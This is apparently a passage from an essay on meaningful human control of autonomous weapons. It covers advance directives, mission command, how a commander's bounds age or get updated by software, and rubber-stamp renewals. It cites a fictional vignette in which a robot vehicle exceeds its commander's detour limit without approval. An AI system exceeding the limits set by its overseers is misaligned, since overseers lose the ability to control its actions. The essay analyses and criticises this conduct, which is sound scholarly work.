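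The comparison has two further weaknesses. A medical directive usually guides a relative and a doctor, who can see the patient and work out what she would have wanted, but nobody does this for a jammed munition. A patient also decides mainly about risks to herself, whereas the refugees on the bus never agreed to be put at risk. Devitt considers the objection that commanders don't endanger themselves by signing, and answers that they risk legal responsibility and lasting moral distress. Those risks may make commanders sign more carefully, but they don't give the refugees a say in the decision.

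*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses Devitt's term for a looser kind of directive. It builds on mission command, a military practice in which a superior sets the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to a subordinate. Devitt's directive would list permitted actions for a range of scenarios, whereas Hepworth and colleagues would have the machine work out its own actions from the commander's intent, within bounds.

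Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a fictional robot vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander tells it to stay concealed and to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, which fails, and takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about this partway through and approves. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative one would expect from a human subordinate.

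The example shows why a purpose can stay valid after detailed instructions go out of date. Getting the casualty to surgery still made sense after the fallen tree had made the instruction to follow the track useless. But the vehicle also went beyond a limit while nobody could stop it. The equivalent in the armour mission would be a munition leaving its box because the tanks had gone elsewhere. A commander who disapproves of the vehicle's detour can turn it round, but he cannot reverse deaths a munition has already caused.

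A munition could more safely use its commander's intent to do less than its bounds allow. If it were given the purpose of stopping an assault, and could detect that the assault had failed, it might stop striking at 10:00. But recognising a failed assault is much harder than recognising a fallen tree, and the vignette is an illustration, not a test of working software.

### A shell already in flight

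A defender of old bounds can answer the whole argument with the example of an artillery shell. A gunner fires at an ammunition truck, the shell is in the air for 30 seconds, and a child runs up to the truck after 20. Nobody would say that the shell no longer carried the gunner's judgment when it landed. The defender can then ask why a delay of six hours should be any different.

Devitt's 2021 chapter discusses a similar case, beginning with deaths caused by an arrow. She writes that for most of history, people have accepted such deaths as terrible but not immoral, because the person who fired did the best he could with what he knew. She then imagines a child walking into a targeted building and a projectile that could abort by itself. She thinks preventing the harm "seems just".

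In her second example, we forgive the gunner because he couldn't have known the child was there and couldn't have stopped the shell. Neither reason implies that he decided to fire at a truck with a child beside it, and he would have waited if he had seen the child first. The comparison therefore shows that a person can be blameless for a strike he would never have chosen, but not that his judgment covered the strike.

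Suppose an otherwise ordinary shell took six hours to reach a bridge. Any careful officer would hesitate to fire it without somebody watching the bridge and a way to divert the shell. The time between firing and impact therefore matters even when a person has chosen the target.

Some weapons choose their own targets but strike soon after release. The CBU-105, an American bomb that Work describes, releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each munition selects a vehicle and attacks it within seconds. A person has chosen the group, though not the individual vehicles, and little can change before impact. Work points out that supervising all the munitions would take 40 operators, and he is right that this would add very little judgment.

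The munitions in the armour mission fly for hours with an open choice of target. Even if a shell endangered a whole square kilometre for its 30 seconds of flight, the mission's area multiplied by its duration would be 72,000 times the shell's. The shell is a good comparison only for the last few seconds of a munition's dive.

### Is age the right measure?

The human judgment in a weapon's bounds does not always fade steadily with time. CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine fielded in 1979, held a torpedo and listened for hostile submarines. According to CNAS, it ignored surface ships, had no civilian objects around it, and would lie where friendly submarines knew to keep away. So even after three months on the seabed, its bounds could still match what its commander wanted almost perfectly.

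In a city, bounds can fail within ten minutes. Suppose a commander sends a munition to hunt rocket launchers in a few streets during an air-raid alarm, while live video shows nobody outside. Six minutes later the all-clear sounds and people come out of the shelters. His bounds are three months newer than CAPTOR's, but they are much further from what their commander would now want.

Boulanin and colleagues say that more distance in time and space generally makes a weapon's effects less predictable, but they too say that this depends on the type of weapon and where it is used.

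The Pentagon also treated time as one factor among several. According to CNAS, when Pentagon leaders decided against LOCAAS, the loitering munition, they were worried about the size of the search area as well as the length of the mission. LOCAAS could search about 160 square kilometres, somewhat more than the box in the armour mission.

Time alone does not weaken a person's responsibility. Devitt's 2023 chapter gives the example of someone who plants a garden and feels responsible for the harvest six months later. Likewise, the commander who made his decision at 04:00 remains answerable for a munition that strikes at noon, and the age of the bounds should not excuse him. But by noon his decision may no longer fit the situation.

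Age is still useful as a backstop, because a munition can measure it without a sensor or a message.

### Would the commander issue the same bounds again?

A better test is whether the person who approved the bounds, knowing the present facts, would issue them again for the rest of the flight. If he would, they still express his judgment, however old they are; otherwise, the munition is following bounds he would now withdraw.

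In the medical comparison, Devitt notes that a directive is less valid if the patient was poorly informed and would have chosen differently with better information. She is concerned with what people knew when they signed. The reissue test extends the idea to facts that change afterwards.

The mine passes the test after three months, though it would fail on the day of a ceasefire. The munition in the city fails after six minutes. The result for the armour mission is less clear. The table assumes that the convoy is the only civilian traffic in the box and takes two hours to cross it on foot.

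| Time | Age of bounds | What has happened | Would he issue them again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | 2 h | Roads still empty | Yes |
| 07:30 | 3.5 h | Convoy enters the box | No |
| 09:30 | 5.5 h | Convoy leaves | Yes |
| 10:00 | 6 h | Assault on the town fails | No |

The bounds fit the situation better at 09:30 than at 07:30, even though they are two hours older. No measure based on age could show this improvement, because the bounds only get older.

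In the version of the mission where a drone pilot spots the convoy, the commander actually decides at 07:45 to bar strikes near the road. Any munition that misses the update still carries bounds that he set and has since rejected.

The test also helps show how much judgment remains, because the commander may object to only part of a set of bounds. Suppose he would bar strikes within 500 metres of a straight road across the box. That removes 10 of the box's 100 square kilometres, and he would still approve the bounds for the other 90. He would probably approve less than 90% of the likely strikes, though, since tanks also use roads.

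An attack can pass the test and still be unlawful. At 06:00 the commander would issue the same bounds again because the roads happen to be empty, but his launch was probably unlawful under the legal tests described earlier. A reckless commander might reissue any bounds, however poor. The test measures whether bounds still match the commander's judgment, so it is worth applying only if that judgment was sound when he set them.

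Old limits still reflect a commander's judgment if the commander would approve them again knowing the present facts. Nobody can apply this test to a munition whose communications are jammed over ground that nobody is watching, because the present facts are unknown. The test is mainly useful before launch, when staff can ask what might happen later that would make the commander refuse to approve the same limits. If refugees might be on the road, staff can prohibit strikes there, and if the assault might fail, they can shorten the time limit. Investigators can also apply the test after a strike, when they know what was there.

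### Bounds that software keeps up to date

Suppose a reconnaissance drone follows the convoy and its software moves the barred zone to match, sending the munitions new coordinates every few seconds. The coordinates are almost perfectly current, and the commander would probably approve every version of the zone, but he hasn't seen any of them.

How much of the commander's judgment remains depends on what the software changes. If the commander wrote "no strikes within 500 metres of civilian vehicles", and the software only measures where those vehicles are, the rule is still the commander's, and the munitions apply it better than they could with a fixed zone. If the software also cuts the distance to 200 metres because it rates the tanks as a greater threat, it trades the safety of the people on the buses against a military advantage. No person weighed that trade-off, although a person chose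 the software. Boulanin and colleagues argue that such a trade-off requires a human value judgment that nobody can reduce to fixed numbers.

Schmitt and Thurnher, who would let a force set an acceptable level of civilian harm for each type of target, might reply that a person could approve the formula in advance. The weapon would then apply an old judgment to new measurements, and the commander could test the formula on simulated cases before launch. Relying on that approval becomes hard to defend when the formula produces a result that would surprise the commander.

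The refugees might not care whether a person or software draws the zone. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish ethical approaches based on results from those based on how people decide, and the two lead to different conclusions here. Judged by results, a zone that software moves with the convoy is far better than one set by a person that protects an empty stretch of road. If a commander switched the software off because of an argument about human judgment, people would be killed.

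The earlier rule for updates, that restrictions take effect at once and new permissions wait for checks, also suits changes made by software. The software could add restrictions by itself, but a person would have to lift them. This would apply even to a protected zone that moves with a convoy, because each move lifts a restriction behind the convoy as it adds one in front. If the camera loses three buses behind trees, the software may register them as gone and allow attacks on that stretch of road again. The old zone should stay closed to attack until somebody has checked that nobody was left behind.

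### Renewals approved by habit

The opposite problem arises when a person approves every renewal without thinking. With a 15-minute window and a six-hour flight, an officer has to renew the bounds about two dozen times. By the tenth, he may press the button as soon as the new pictures appear, but the records would still show a human decision every 15 minutes.

Roff and Moyes start from the premise that pressing a fire button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any substantive sense. The same should hold for a button that extends permission to fire. Boulanin and colleagues do not settle when a person's approval of a machine's proposal is enough engagement. They also warn of a "moral buffer", in which people come to feel that the machine is responsible. A screen that shows a green tick beside "bounds still valid" would encourage that feeling.

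Habit is hard to spot because it usually leads to the right answer. At the rate assumed earlier, each 15-minute period has a 5 per cent chance of a relevant change. An officer who never looks at the pictures would therefore be right about 95 per cent of the time, and would make no mistakes in three missions out of ten.

A better test is whether the officer would have refused if the pictures had been different. If he would have pressed the button even when they showed a road full of buses, he hasn't judged that the road is empty, even if it is. Devitt describes a similar test for knowledge from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they wouldn't believe it were it false. Nozick's test is separate from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition, although both are called tracking.

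Commanders could test officers by slipping false pictures into the sequence, some of them showing buses on the road. If an officer caught 30 buses in a row, commanders could be 95 per cent confident that he would miss fewer than about one in ten. Most of this testing would have to happen in training, since a false picture during a mission might stop the munitions when troops needed them. Officers may be more alert in training than at five in the morning on the third day of an offensive, so the results would probably overstate how well they would do in combat.

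Renewal can also require the officer to look at the new picture, for example by having him mark every civilian vehicle on it. If he only had to click "confirm", he could do so without looking. If permission lapses unless he does the work, his laziness will lead to a missed chance to hit a tank rather than someone's death.

Devitt also worries about box-ticking, but one of her suggestions could make it worse. She expects the first advance control directive for a weapon to take a lot of work, after which forces would build up a library of documents to draw on. The library would save time and preserve what earlier staffs had learned, but it would also make it easy to copy last month's directive, change the map and sign it. A commander who did that would be approving a judgment made about a different district, even though the signature was new.

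Shorter windows keep the information fresh, but they also make careful renewal harder because they require more approvals, and repetition makes people stop looking. If each check takes ten minutes, 24 checks take four of the six hours, and few officers could study pictures of the same fields for that long without losing concentration. Over a 4-square-kilometre box, one good check would cover the whole flight at the same risk, and an officer is much more likely to take one check seriously than 24.
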